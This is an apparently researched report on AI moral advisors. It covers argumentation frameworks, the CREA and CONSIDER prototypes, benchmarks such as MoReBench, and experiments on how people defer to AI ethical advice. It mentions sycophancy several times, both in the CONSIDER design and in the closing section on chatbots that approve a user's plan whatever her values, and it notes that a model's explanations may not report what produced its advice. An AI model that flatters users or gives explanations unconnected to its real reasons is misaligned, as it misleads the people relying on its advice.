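The group's views will change as members join, leave and reconsider. Voting models are the easiest to update, because the system can replace one member's model and recount the votes. In WeBuildAI, 13 participants wrote their own rules and then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models. People can add new cards and arrows to a moral graph, but someone has to decide when the old ones expire. Updating a group statement takes another round of drafting, and the system has to record a date for each norm it learns from conversation.

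A few changed rankings can reverse a group's decision. Under the Borda rule, Dana's group chose the exception for family visits by 110 points to 105. If two of the exception's 35 supporters adopted the ranking of the 25 members who dislike rules, the ban would win by 107 points to 106. People often change their answers to hard questions within two weeks, so two members could easily switch by chance. The group could require a new result to hold in two surveys some months apart before the advisor adopts it.

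The advisor should also tell members whether the group's average view shifted because people changed their minds or because the membership changed. If 30 people who all oppose rules join, the average shifts even though nobody has reconsidered anything. The older members may accept this as normal, or they may suspect that someone recruited the newcomers to win the vote. As with Dana's own profile, the advisor should ask for members' opinions before showing them its summary, because some may otherwise repeat it.

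Keeping an AI up to date with a community's values takes time that members may not have. Eight of the 23 participants in WeBuildAI dropped out during the year because their jobs or schedules changed. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of repeated consultations when nothing tangible comes of them. A community could survey a different sample of members each time, with extra places for small minorities, and tell everyone what changed as a result.

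None of these studies tested who should approve a revision. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that people who contribute models to a shared AI system could govern it through a Borda vote like WeBuildAI's, but its researchers assembled and ran the systems centrally. The developer could approve revisions quickly, but then an outsider would decide the group's values. If approval took only a simple majority, that majority could rewrite the rules that protect everyone else.

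One option is to let the advisor update its description of what members think without asking anyone, as long as members can inspect it and correct their own part. Members would decide on changes to the rules it applies on the group's behalf, or to how much each person's vote counts, through whatever body already makes their decisions. Changing the moral minimum should be harder still, and the people it protects should have a veto. In Dana's group, the annual meeting could decide whether the ban replaces the exception for families. Until then, the advisor would tell her that the rule still allows the visit and that opinion in the group is moving against it.

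## How can an advisor argue and explain instead of handing down verdicts?

An advisor that knows Dana's values and her climate group's rules could simply tell her to stay home this weekend. Lara objects that people learn nothing from advice they only have to accept or reject. Lara also expects people to become more reluctant to reconsider their values if they think a reliable computer has based its advice on them, even though someone like Dana may have given the advisor her values without much thought.

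An advisor could meet this objection by questioning Dana about her own answer, or by giving her an argument she can check and dispute.

### Questioning the user's answer

Lara's proposed Socratic assistant, SocrAI, would look for weaknesses in the user's own answer. Suppose Dana says, "I'll fly home this weekend, because my parents need me and one passenger makes no difference." SocrAI could question her about:

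- Facts: does she know whether airlines cut flights when fewer people book?
- Concepts: what does "need" mean here, when neither parent is ill?
- Logic: if her parents need company, does it follow that she has to provide it?
- Consistency: would she accept "one passenger makes no difference" from a friend who was flying to a beach?

SocrAI would also tell her how the main ethical theories approach the problem, and might use virtual reality to show her the situation from her mother's perspective. She could ask at any point where a piece of information came from.

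Lara wants SocrAI to take no position on which values are right and to judge only how well people reason. One worry is that this would train people to defend any view. He replies that many widely accepted moral positions would fail if they had to be consistent, conceptually clear and supported by facts.

The assistant might be less neutral than Lara intends. He thinks people must be able to justify moral values from an impersonal standpoint that gives everyone's interests equal consideration. Dana's belief that she owes her parents more than she owes strangers could fail that test, just as it would have troubled Firth's ideal observer. She might pass by defending a general rule that everyone may put their own parents first, but SocrAI's designers would have to decide whether that counts as an impersonal justification.

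Lara admits that many people won't enjoy having their views closely questioned, and expects SocrAI to appeal mainly to those who already want to examine their lives. Someone with an hour left to book a ticket may prefer a recommendation with reasons she can inspect.

### How arguments attack one another

An argumentation framework is a set of arguments with a record of which attacks which. Phan Minh Dung, a computer scientist, published the standard version in 1995. It ignores the content of the arguments and uses only the attacks to work out which arguments can be accepted together. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) gives the basic rule that a program can accept an argument only if the argument has no attackers or the program has rejected all of them. The program rejects an argument when it accepts one of that argument's attackers.

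Dana's decision might produce four arguments:

| Argument | Value it serves | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A: Fly to see your parents | Family | B |
| B: Don't fly | Climate | A |
| C: The train also gets you there | Family | A |
| D: The train line is closed | None, because it is a fact | C |

Nothing attacks D, so the program accepts that the line is closed and rejects the train. Flying and not flying attack each other, which leaves two possible answers. A program with a cautious rule would accept neither and one with a bolder rule would report both, but Dana would still not know whether to fly.

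Value-based argumentation, which the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon developed, uses a person's ranking of values to break such ties. An attack fails if the argument under attack serves a value that the person ranks higher than the attacking argument's value. Attacks between arguments that serve the same value succeed. So do attacks based on facts, such as the closure of a train line, because facts don't depend on how a person ranks values.

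If Dana ranks family first, the climate argument's attack on flying fails. The train would be a good reason not to fly, because it serves family too, but the line is closed, so the program accepts flying and rejects staying on the ground. If she ranks the climate first, the attack on flying succeeds, flying's attack on the climate argument fails, and the program advises her to stay at home.

| | Train line closed | Train line open |
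|---|---|---|
| Family first | Fly | Take the train |
| Climate first | Stay at home | Take the train |

When the train line is open, the program has no argument against taking the train, so it accepts that option and rejects flying. That removes the only objection to the climate argument, and Dana can act on both values. The advisor doesn't need to know how she ranks them, so it should check whether the trains are running before it asks her to choose between her parents and the climate.

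A ranking is cruder than the weights in a choice model. Under "family first," Dana should fly out for a dull weekend just as she should for a funeral, because both serve family. An advisor could handle this by storing different rankings for different situations, which is also how Dana describes her own view.

### What Dana can dispute

Suppose the line is closed, and the advisor has family first in its profile of Dana. It tells her, "The train isn't running, and you rank family above the climate, so I suggest you fly." She could object to several parts of this:

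| Dana's objection | Change to the argument | Change to her profile | New advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The line reopened this morning." | The advisor checks and removes D | None | Take the train |
| "Not for an ordinary weekend." | The climate now outranks family | Climate first for ordinary visits, family first when a parent is ill | Stay at home |
| "That isn't family. I'd be going out of guilt." | A now serves avoiding guilt, which she ranks last | Past visits of this kind count for less as evidence that she puts family first | Stay at home |
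| "I promised Dad." | A new argument for going, which serves keeping promises | A new value, which the advisor has to ask her to rank | Depends on the ranking |

An advisor that recorded only that Dana had rejected its advice would wrongly conclude from her first objection that she cares less about her family, when its information about the trains was out of date. It would also treat her objections about ordinary weekends and guilt as the same because both lead her to stay at home, though they could lead to different choices later. The objection about ordinary weekends changes her ranking, and the new ranking would favor flying if a parent fell ill. The objection about guilt changes only what the advisor thinks these visits are for, not her ranking.

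Dana's objections can be mistaken or convenient. If she finds a new reason to overrule the advisor every time she wants to fly, her corrections may show what she feels like doing that weekend rather than what she values. The advisor could apply a correction to the current decision and ask her whether it should also apply to future visits.

### A robot that justifies its actions

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) applies formal argumentation to a robot that assists an elderly person. Ethicists judged which of two actions was better in a number of cases, and a program derived a general principle from their judgments. The robot scores each possible action on seven duties, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for strong fulfilment, then uses the principle to rank the actions.

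In one example, the robot has reminded a patient to take some medicine and the patient has refused. These are the duties that distinguish four of its options:

| Action | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy | Stay ready for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that it will notify an overseer | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Notify the overseer now | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Charge its battery | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
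| Look for another task | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The robot warns the patient because no argument attacks that action under the principle. It rejects charging its battery because preventing harm matters more here than staying ready, even though a warning interferes somewhat with the patient's autonomy. Warning and charging both score −1 on doing good, so the explanation omits that duty. Notifying the overseer prevents no more harm than a warning and interferes more with the patient's autonomy.

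The same method can handle disputed facts. If the robot's sensors report that its battery is both low and full, and the robot has information that the battery is faulty, it accepts the low reading and rejects the full one.

The patient can't change any of this, because the principle comes from the ethicists. The explanation also only cites a clause of the principle, which lists minimum differences between scores. Liao and colleagues had not yet connected the clauses to the cases behind them, so someone who asked why harm outweighed readiness could not see which judgments led to that result. An advisor for Dana could link each ranking to the conversation in which she stated it, so she could check whether she meant it to apply to this visit.

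### Jiminy: arguments from several parties

Dana's relatives and her climate group may also have arguments for or against her flight. Jiminy, named after the cricket who is Pinocchio's conscience, is a design for combining the norms of several parties to advise a machine instead of a person. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains that software represents each party because a machine may have to decide too quickly for people to send in their views.

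*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where the drug is illegal. The family's norms favour telling only the parents, the law requires a call to the police, and the manufacturer wants to protect its customers' privacy. The teenager could argue that medical use is legal, but an observation shows that the use is recreational. This leaves two internally consistent sets of arguments, one for calling the police and one against.

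This version of Jiminy compares the values behind each whole set, whereas Bench-Capon's method makes individual attacks fail. In the example, legality ranks highest and health lowest. One comparison rule requires a set to contain something at least as important as each value in the other set, and under that rule the case for calling the police wins. Another requires everything in a set to be at least as important as the lowest value in the other. Both sets meet this requirement because both include health, so the result is a tie. Anyone disputing the call to the police would therefore need to know the comparison rule as well as the ranking.

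Jiminy's explanation has three parts: the rules and observations that lead to the recommendation, the reason this set of arguments beat the other, and the reply to each objection. The second part is useful because people often want to know why a system chose one option over another.

The 2023 design tries to settle disagreements before it puts one party above another. It first examines each party's norms separately, then puts everyone's arguments into one framework. If that fails, it combines the norms themselves, which can produce arguments that no party could make alone. Suppose Dana's climate group permits flights to visit family, and her relatives count her godmother as family. The two norms permit a flight to see the godmother only when they are combined.

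Combining norms can also add new conflicts without resolving any, as it does in the main example, where a smart speaker records a possible threat to society. Jiminy then applies rules about who takes priority. The law outranks the users if the recordings suggest a serious danger; otherwise, the users outrank the law. These priorities can cancel one argument's attack on another or reverse its direction.

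Liao and colleagues take the priority rules as given, but Dana's group would probably argue most about what those rules should be. The 2018 design also assumes that each party's values stay the same while the machine is in use, which is unrealistic for a group like Dana's.

### CREA: language models that deliberate in stages

The argument systems above need someone to write the arguments or rules in a form that a computer can use. Language models can work from an ordinary description of a dilemma. Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, built a system called CREA in which language models follow a procedure of 20 steps, divided into four stages:

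1. In the cognitive stage, the system makes an intuitive judgment and compares it with ethical principles. If they agree, it goes almost straight to the final stage.
2. In the reflective stage, it looks for alternatives and counterarguments, and scores the considerations for and against each possible judgment.
3. In the equilibration stage, it adopts a judgment if the points in favour exceed the points against by at least 30. Otherwise it makes further adjustments.
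4. In the evaluation stage, it checks the result for consistency, justification and likely consequences.

The procedure follows the idea of reflective equilibrium, and users can read every step. However, a language model supplies the starting intuition, and the principles come from general ethical theory. For Dana, the system would have to start from her own judgment and profile. Otherwise it might reconcile judgments and principles that are not hers.

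Kim and Ahn compared four versions on 20 dilemmas, with 500 runs of each. They scored the advice out of 5 for consistency, justification, agreement with ethical principles, and how well it followed the procedure.

| Version | Following the procedure | Average of all four scores, compared with one model | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model does everything | 4.57 | — | 56 seconds |
| One model works in several separate roles | 3.98 | −0.162 | 73 seconds |
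| Five models contribute at certain steps | 4.07 | −0.045 | 119 seconds |
| Five models, plus a library of principles and an archive of past cases | 4.10 | −0.003 | 207 seconds |

The most elaborate version took almost four times as long as the simplest and had about the same average score. But the procedural scores are not comparable, because the scoring models were given all the steps of the simplest version together and only one step at a time for the others. For those other versions, they could not check whether a step had used the earlier ones correctly.

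On the other three measures, dividing the work into roles made no significant difference. The most elaborate version scored higher than the simplest by 0.12 for consistency, 0.21 for justification and 0.13 for agreement with principles. Consulting several models may therefore help a little, but the five models that produced the advice also scored it, and they may miss the same flaws. In an earlier test of the 20-step procedure, language models gave it an average of 4.25 out of 5, while five human experts who assessed 25 runs gave it 3.85.

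### CONSIDER: an opponent to argue with

CREA's users read the result of the models' arguments, but users of CONSIDER, the prototype described earlier that summarizes moral disagreements, have to argue too. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* describes CONSIDER as a tool for subjects such as abortion and war, where people may start from incompatible values and have no middle position to reach. It draws on John Stuart Mill's view that an opposing opinion is worth hearing even if it is wrong, because it helps people understand their own.

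The user picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question. A language model asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for the user to confirm or correct. Another model prepares a realistic opponent, with core values, commitments it won't give up, and a main reason for rejecting the user's position. Preparing the opponent before the debate is meant to stop it from drifting towards the user's wording or conceding out of sycophancy. The debate follows, and then an analysis of what the two sides said.

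During the debate, the AI tries to separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. If Dana had decided to stay at home, her opponent might say that the plane will leave without her anyway and that children belong with their ageing parents. Evidence about how airlines respond to demand is relevant to the first claim, but it can't settle what children owe their parents. In her argument graph, Dana would answer the first claim with a fact and the second by reconsidering how she ranks her values. CONSIDER can help her see this difference, but it can't look up the evidence.

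Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026 and discussed its risks. Users might adopt the AI's wording of their values, treat the conversation as a contest, or become more entrenched. They might also come to prefer arguing with an AI because it is easier than arguing with people. The developers have not yet tested how the prototype affects users, so both the risks and the benefits are unconfirmed.

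### Does the explanation report what produced the advice?

A language model can write a convincing explanation for almost any recommendation. It generates explanations the same way it generates other text, so the reasons it gives may not be the ones that led to its advice. Kim and Ahn point out that a model given the same dilemma twice can reach different judgments for different reasons, and that its output alone doesn't reveal how it reached either one.

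Suppose a language model recommends that Dana fly and gives her father's poor health as the reason. Its advice may have depended on something else, such as the order in which she described her options. She could remove the remark about her father and ask again several times, since the answers vary. If the model still recommends flying, now because her mother is lonely, the advice did not depend on her father's health, and the original explanation was at best incomplete. This test covers only the influences that someone thinks to change.

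An argument graph avoids this problem when a program calculates the advice from it. The steps in the calculation are the explanation, and with four arguments Dana can repeat them by hand. She can also change her ranking and check whether the advice changes as it should.

An explanation can be reliable even if the system produces it after the decision and by a different method. The eldercare robot chooses an action by sorting its options, and the argument graph comes afterwards. Liao and colleagues prove that the graph accepts exactly those actions that could come first in the sorted list, so it cannot justify an action that the robot's principle would not have chosen. There is no such guarantee when a language model explains its advice afterwards.

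CREA falls somewhere in between. A user can check with simple arithmetic that the winning judgment won by 30 points. But language models assign the points, and the reasons they write may not explain why one consideration received 70 and another 40.

The same problem arises if a language model builds Dana's graph from a conversation. It could attach the wrong value to an argument, invent an attack, or leave out something she said. The program would then calculate correctly from a poor description of her views. To catch such errors, the advisor could show her each argument and attack before giving advice. A fresh copy of the model could also build a second graph from the same conversation for comparison.

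The graph still makes omissions easier to find. Suppose Dana has mentioned that her brother will be with their parents that weekend. If his visit is missing from the graph, she knows the calculation didn't include it, and she can add it. If a paragraph of advice doesn't mention the visit, she can't tell whether the model left it out, gave it little weight, or used it without mentioning it.

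## How good is AI moral advice, and do its reasons help people judge?

Dana can check the steps in an argument graph, but a correct calculation can still give her bad advice. In blind comparisons, people find ethical advice from a language model about as useful as an expert columnist's. Models do less well on tests of reasoning, where they usually avoid recommending harm but often fail to weigh competing considerations. Reasons also don't seem to make people more selective, since people in experiments followed plausible advice about as readily without reasons as with them.

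### Why agreeing with people is a weak test

Most tests of moral ability compare a model's verdicts with people's, as Delphi's makers did. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models' moral competence. All but one looked at verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowdworkers or experts.

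Reasonable people disagree on hard questions, so there is often no correct answer for a model to match. If half of Dana's friends think she should fly, a model that advises her to stay at home hasn't made a mistake. Snoswell and colleagues would instead check whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it gives adequate reasons, and whether it treats similar cases alike. Only ten of the papers checked that verdicts were reasonable. None checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that produced its verdict.

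The test cases also tend to give the model the relevant facts and little else. A typical one might read, "Dana cares about the climate. Her parents are well, and her brother is visiting them this weekend. Should she fly?" The real Dana might talk about her job for ten minutes, mention her brother's plans in passing, and never say how her parents are. An advisor would have to notice that the brother matters and ask about the parents. Snoswell and colleagues say the usual approach is like doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. They found only one paper that made models pick out the relevant facts from a raw stream of information, and three that tested whether models know when they need more. Little is therefore known about how much worse models do when nobody has sorted the facts for them.

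### Scoring the reasoning

A model that reaches a sensible verdict for bad reasons may go wrong in the next case. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests the reasoning. In its framework, a moral assistant lists the possible actions and the likely consequences of each. It then turns abstract values into rules for the situation and checks the consequences against those rules. For Dana, "loyalty" might become "go if your parents would otherwise be alone", a rule that would not apply during her brother's visit.

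Their benchmark tests deductive reasoning (working out what must follow from the premises) and abductive reasoning (looking for the most plausible interpretation or explanation). The models they tested, all of them open, varied considerably in performance and had particular trouble with abductive reasoning. An advisor needs abductive reasoning because a definition of loyalty isn't enough to determine what loyalty requires of Dana this weekend.

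For *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2025) had 53 experts in moral philosophy write criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. In 59% of the dilemmas the AI advises a person, and in the rest it acts on its own. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018.

In one dilemma, students rely so heavily on an AI chess tutor that they are losing the ability to think for themselves, but reducing its help might hurt them in an upcoming tournament. GPT-5-mini weighed the two concerns against each other and suggested adapting the amount of help. Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that the tutor might hinder learning, but its conclusion didn't take this into account.

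The table shows the percentage of criteria that some of the models satisfied.

| Model | Identifies what matters | Weighs it logically | Helps the person decide | Avoids harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 83.9 |
| Average of all 14 models | 52.7 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

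These scores are for the models' thinking traces, the reasoning they write before they answer. For the closed models, the traces are usually only summaries of that reasoning. A larger model may also do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which could explain why the largest model in a family never scored highest overall. Across the 14 models, trace quality was only loosely related to the quality of the final answers, which are what Dana would read.

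A score of 50% is also not as bad as it sounds. When experts wrote their own high-quality reasoning for 30 of the dilemmas, in about 500 words each, they averaged 0.53 to 0.55 on a weighted score with a maximum of 1. Meeting all the criteria evidently requires more than a good human advisor would usually write down.

Chiu and colleagues used a language model, GPT-oss-120b, to mark the models' reasoning. CREA's models scored their own advice, whereas Chiu and colleagues first checked their judge against human experts, and it matched them fairly well. However, GPT-oss-120b also marked its own reasoning.

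All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have overtaken them. Neither the paper nor the summary, *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), has scores for models released in 2026. Those models' progress in mathematics and programming is a poor guide to their moral reasoning, because scores in those subjects barely correlated with moral reasoning among the models tested. *MORU, a Benchmark for Generalized Moral Compassion* reports results for a few slightly newer models on a different test, and its scores are not comparable with MoReBench's. GPT-5.2 came first on that test with 84.4%, and every model was weak on intellectual humility.

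### A language model against an expert columnist

Another way to judge advice is to ask people which answer they find more useful. For *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took 20 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. They gave GPT-4 one of his replies as a style example and had it answer the same letters.

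The first study had 187 participants: 100 members of the public, 69 business students, and a panel of 18 academics and clergy. None of them knew who had written which reply. Those who rated single replies found the two sources about equally useful, with ratings roughly a tenth of a point apart on a seven-point scale. Those who saw both replies chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The preference was clearest among the public, who chose it 59.6% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so their result could easily be due to chance.

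The second study divided 642 people into three groups.

| What people saw | What they chose between | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Getting advice from a human expert or from an AI | 27.4% |
| Both replies, with their sources | Which reply is more useful | 46.8% |
| Both replies, without their sources | Which reply is more useful | 53.7% |

Each participant was in only one group, so the study didn't observe anyone changing their mind, although Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* describes participants as resistant at first and more accepting once they saw the advice. The first group also answered a different question, which Meincke and colleagues acknowledge could account for some of the rise from 27% to 47%. The comparison between the last two groups is more reliable, and there, naming the sources lowered the AI's figure by about 7 percentage points.

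Appiah's own explanation, as Terwiesch reports it, is that the AI is persuasive and has found a "cultural average". If he is right, its advice will appeal to most readers of a column but may not suit someone with unusual values. The raters had not written the letters themselves, so they could judge only whether the advice would be useful to someone in the letter writer's position.

GPT-4 did worse on four letters, where people who saw its reply were less likely to choose the AI than the first group, who had not seen it. These letters were less emotional, and Appiah had told the writers clearly what to do, while GPT-4's replies were abstract. Chiu and colleagues noticed that the thinking traces of two Claude models similarly tended to propose a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps.

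### Do reasons make people more selective?

Explanations are supposed to protect a person's independence. If Dana can see why the advisor recommends that she fly, she can refuse when the reasons are poor. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) tested how much difference the reasons make.

In May 2023, researchers asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Before answering, everyone read advice for or against pushing, either with an argument or without one. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some people that it came from a "moral advisor" and others that it came from ChatGPT. The table shows how many people then thought that pushing the stranger was right.

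| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| "Moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| "Moral advisor", no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The direction of the advice made a very large difference, but adding an argument had no detectable effect. People did notice the arguments, since they rated advice that included one as more plausible. Krügel and colleagues think that people facing a painful choice welcome any way out and afterwards find reasons for following the advice. *Justification optional*, a later abstract of the experiment, presents this only as a possible explanation.

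The bridge dilemma may exaggerate the effect, because few people have a settled view on pushing a stranger off a bridge. Most can also guess the arguments on both sides, so leaving out an argument removes little information. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday choices instead. In one, a man has promised to sell his uncle an old laptop for $200 and then finds he could sell it online for $300.

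In the third experiment, 663 people gave an initial answer, talked with a chatbot about other problems, and then read its advice to take the selfish option. Some saw good reasons for the advice, and others saw only the recommendation and a neutral restatement of the dilemma. Both groups became more willing to choose selfishly, by an average of about 8 points on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between them. A third group read absurd reasons, such as that the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated, and became less willing to choose selfishly, by about 7 points.

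In another experiment, with 490 people, the chatbot first gave some of them useless advice. For example, it told one person whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance. These people trusted the chatbot less, but its next sensible-sounding advice influenced them about as much as it influenced people who had received good advice throughout.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether a piece of advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. If they are right, reading the advisor's reasons would help Dana reject a recommendation that mentions sentient laptops. It would help her less with "Fly home, because your parents need you", which sounds sensible even if they don't. An advisor is more likely to make this second kind of mistake.

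These experiments don't rule out that reasons help people judge advice, because they compare averages. Good reasons could have persuaded some people and put others off, leaving the average unchanged. A stricter test would be to give everyone a reason that is true for only half of them, such as that their parents are lonely, and check whether those for whom it is false reject the advice more often. The participants also couldn't dispute the advice the way Dana can by correcting an argument graph.

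Still, an advisor shouldn't assume that Dana has weighed its reasons just because it displayed them. It could ask for her answer first, as a Socratic assistant would, or show her the arguments and withhold its recommendation until she replies to them. These experiments didn't test whether either approach makes people more selective.

### The advisor's own priorities

If people defer to advice that merely seems sensible, the advisor's own leanings matter when the user's values don't settle a question. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendship, and men's and women's lives. They used GPT-4o to identify the main value behind each option, and sorted these values into four broad groups. They then had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose one option in each dilemma.

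When two groups of values conflicted, all three models chose care and connection with others least often. They favoured exploration and growth over it in all four forums, though DeepSeek's preference on the men's forum could have been due to chance. If Dana had to choose between a weekend with her parents and a course she wanted to take, these models would probably lean towards the course.

Forcing a choice hides any doubts a model would have expressed, and an option can serve more than one value. Chen and colleagues also didn't compare the models with people. Someone who asks strangers whether to end a friendship may already have good reasons to end it, and human advisors might also recommend ending it. But in Russo and colleagues' comparison, models stressed autonomy more than people did. So models probably do favour the individual, though how strongly is uncertain.

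A user's stated values might override it. Chiu and colleagues tested a version of this by telling models to reason through 150 dilemmas according to a particular ethical theory. Models averaged about 65% for utilitarianism and for Kant's ethics of duty, but 58% for virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7%. Some advisors may therefore serve a utilitarian much better than someone who thinks in terms of character. Dana's reasoning could be even harder to imitate because Dana, like most people, follows no single theory.

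Developers could test an advisor by giving it Dana's question with her own profile, with a profile that reverses her priorities, and with no profile. The answer without a profile would show which way the model leans by default. If the other two answers were nearly the same, the advisor would be making little use of what it had learned about her.

### Advice for one person over months

None of these tests measures whether advice fits a particular person's values over months. MoReBench's experts wrote criteria for situations, without a value profile of the person asking. Meincke and colleagues recorded immediate preferences, and the experiments on reasons measured people's judgments just after they read the advice. Handoko and colleagues list longer conversations, in which a model has to ask for missing context, as future work.

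A better study would follow people through their own decisions for a year. For each decision, the advisor could write one recommendation from the person's profile and another from a stranger's, and the person would rate both without knowing which was which. If people hardly preferred the advice based on their own profile, learning their values would have added little.

Ratings given on the day would still favour persuasive advice, so the researchers would need to ask people again months later whether they stood by what they had done. Dana might give the advisor full marks in March for telling her to stay at home, but wish by September that she had gone. The researchers would also need a comparison group that decided without the advisor, since people often come to approve of their choices anyway.

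## When should an advisor challenge the values it has learned?

Dana's father has fallen twice, and she wants her parents to sell their house and move into a flat near hers. They want to stay. Dana is writing them a letter and asks the advisor to help make it persuasive. She knows that a nurse could visit them at home, but she plans to leave this out and write at length about how much they worry her.

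Both values in her profile favour the plan, since she would see her parents every week and no longer have to fly. An advisor that only applied her values would help her write the letter. If it told her instead that adults have a right to decide where they live, it would correct her with a moral view she never gave it. In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) present this as a dilemma for any advisor that leaves decisions to its users. An advisor that only makes people better informed and more consistent can't improve them much. But if its designers add moral views of their own, users who don't share those views must either obey or remain wrong by the machine's standard, and the advisor comes close to deciding for them.

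### Reasons to stay within the user's values

Dana knows her parents far better than the advisor does, and thoughtful people disagree about how far grown children may go to keep their parents safe. Volkman and Gabriels argue that nobody could check a machine's answers to moral questions without already knowing the right ones.

Accepted opinion is a poor substitute for that knowledge. In 1955, Rosa Parks broke the law in Alabama by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. An advisor that used the law of the time to correct people would have told her to give up the seat.

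Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, argues for personalised advisors over ones with a built-in moral view. A utilitarian advisor, for example, would keep arguing for utilitarianism just as firmly, whatever its user had learned. Lang also thinks that general principles offer little help with decisions such as how to care for a dying parent, because how strong a moral reason is depends partly on the life of the person who has to act on it.

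An advisor can keep to Dana's values and still criticise her plans. In an example from O'Neill and colleagues, Flora is visiting her grandmother and wonders whether to eat the chicken her grandmother has lovingly grilled. The assistant reminds her to think about how her grandmother will feel if she refuses, because Flora has regretted forgetting this on similar occasions. The reminder may change what she does, but the assistant is only holding her to her own standard.

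### Reasons to challenge them

That kind of help assumes that the person's own standards are good enough. If they aren't, the advisor may only help the person apply flawed standards more consistently. Volkman and Gabriels reply that most people would at least improve with clearer thinking and better information. This seems true of Dana, but it is harder to believe of an aspiring eugenicist in Lang's paper, who sincerely thinks that humanity should eradicate disability, by forced sterilisation if necessary. Better information might only make this person more effective at pursuing that goal.

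Another argument for challenge comes from a series of 2025 papers that began with Queloz's *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* Facts about geography have to be consistent with one another, so a language model can use some of them to check others and fill in gaps. Queloz argues that moral truths may not fit together like this, because values conflict and often have no common measure. Someone then has to judge which value matters more in the situation. An AI might learn to predict which considerations Dana finds relevant, but she would still have to decide whether to act on its answer. In deciding, she might learn something about herself that her earlier choices could not have revealed.

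Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, argued against personalised advice, even though Queloz's argument that moral decisions are personal might seem to support it. As *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* summarises the argument, a personalised advisor extrapolates conservatively from what its user already believes, which leaves less room for moral development. A general advisor would do better by exposing people to competing views. For example, an advisor that has learned how much Dana cares about family will tend to offer her reasons to do with family. She might never hear that her parents have already given their answer, which is what would strike a stranger about her letter.

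In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz (2025) develops Leuenberger's argument but concludes that conflicts between values limit general advisors too. A general advisor could describe the conflict between safety and independence to Dana, but it could not judge for her which matters more.

According to Lang, Queloz also objected that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Lang replies that this is a problem only if the advisor dictates the answer. He proposes "co-reasoning", in which the advisor and the user should give each other reasons. The advisor keeps one model of Dana as she is and another of the person she wants to become. If she disowns a value, it asks what changed, and it expects a fuller explanation when the change is large, sudden and hard to explain. It can decline to update its models until she gives one, but it can't stop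 her from acting.

In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz discusses the unequal power between an advisor and the person it advises. If an advisor told Dana that she had felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, she would find that hard to answer. Lang responds in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2026) that strong evidence should be hard to resist. He compares such evidence to hearing the same thing from 30 friends and relatives, or finding the pattern in one's own journal.

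The comparison works for claims about what Dana used to think, but 132 old entries can't show that she was wrong to change her mind. Thirty friends would also have seen different sides of her and could disagree with one another, whereas the advisor has a single record that its own questions helped shape.

*Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* also warns that personalised advice can lead people to treat an injustice as something to fix by improving themselves. If Dana's parents could not afford a nurse, the advisor might help her become a more patient daughter when the real problem was the price of care. Lang answers that whether Dana sees that price as a political issue depends on her own values, and that an advisor that pushed her to see it that way would no longer be personalised. This answer is consistent, but it concedes Leuenberger's point that people may not hear about what their own outlook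 leaves out.

### When the advisor just agrees

The philosophers are arguing about an advisor that is faithful to its user's values and would object if Dana's plan conflicted with what she cares about. A sycophantic advisor would approve of the plan whatever her values were. Sycophancy is the more pressing problem with the chatbots people already use for advice.

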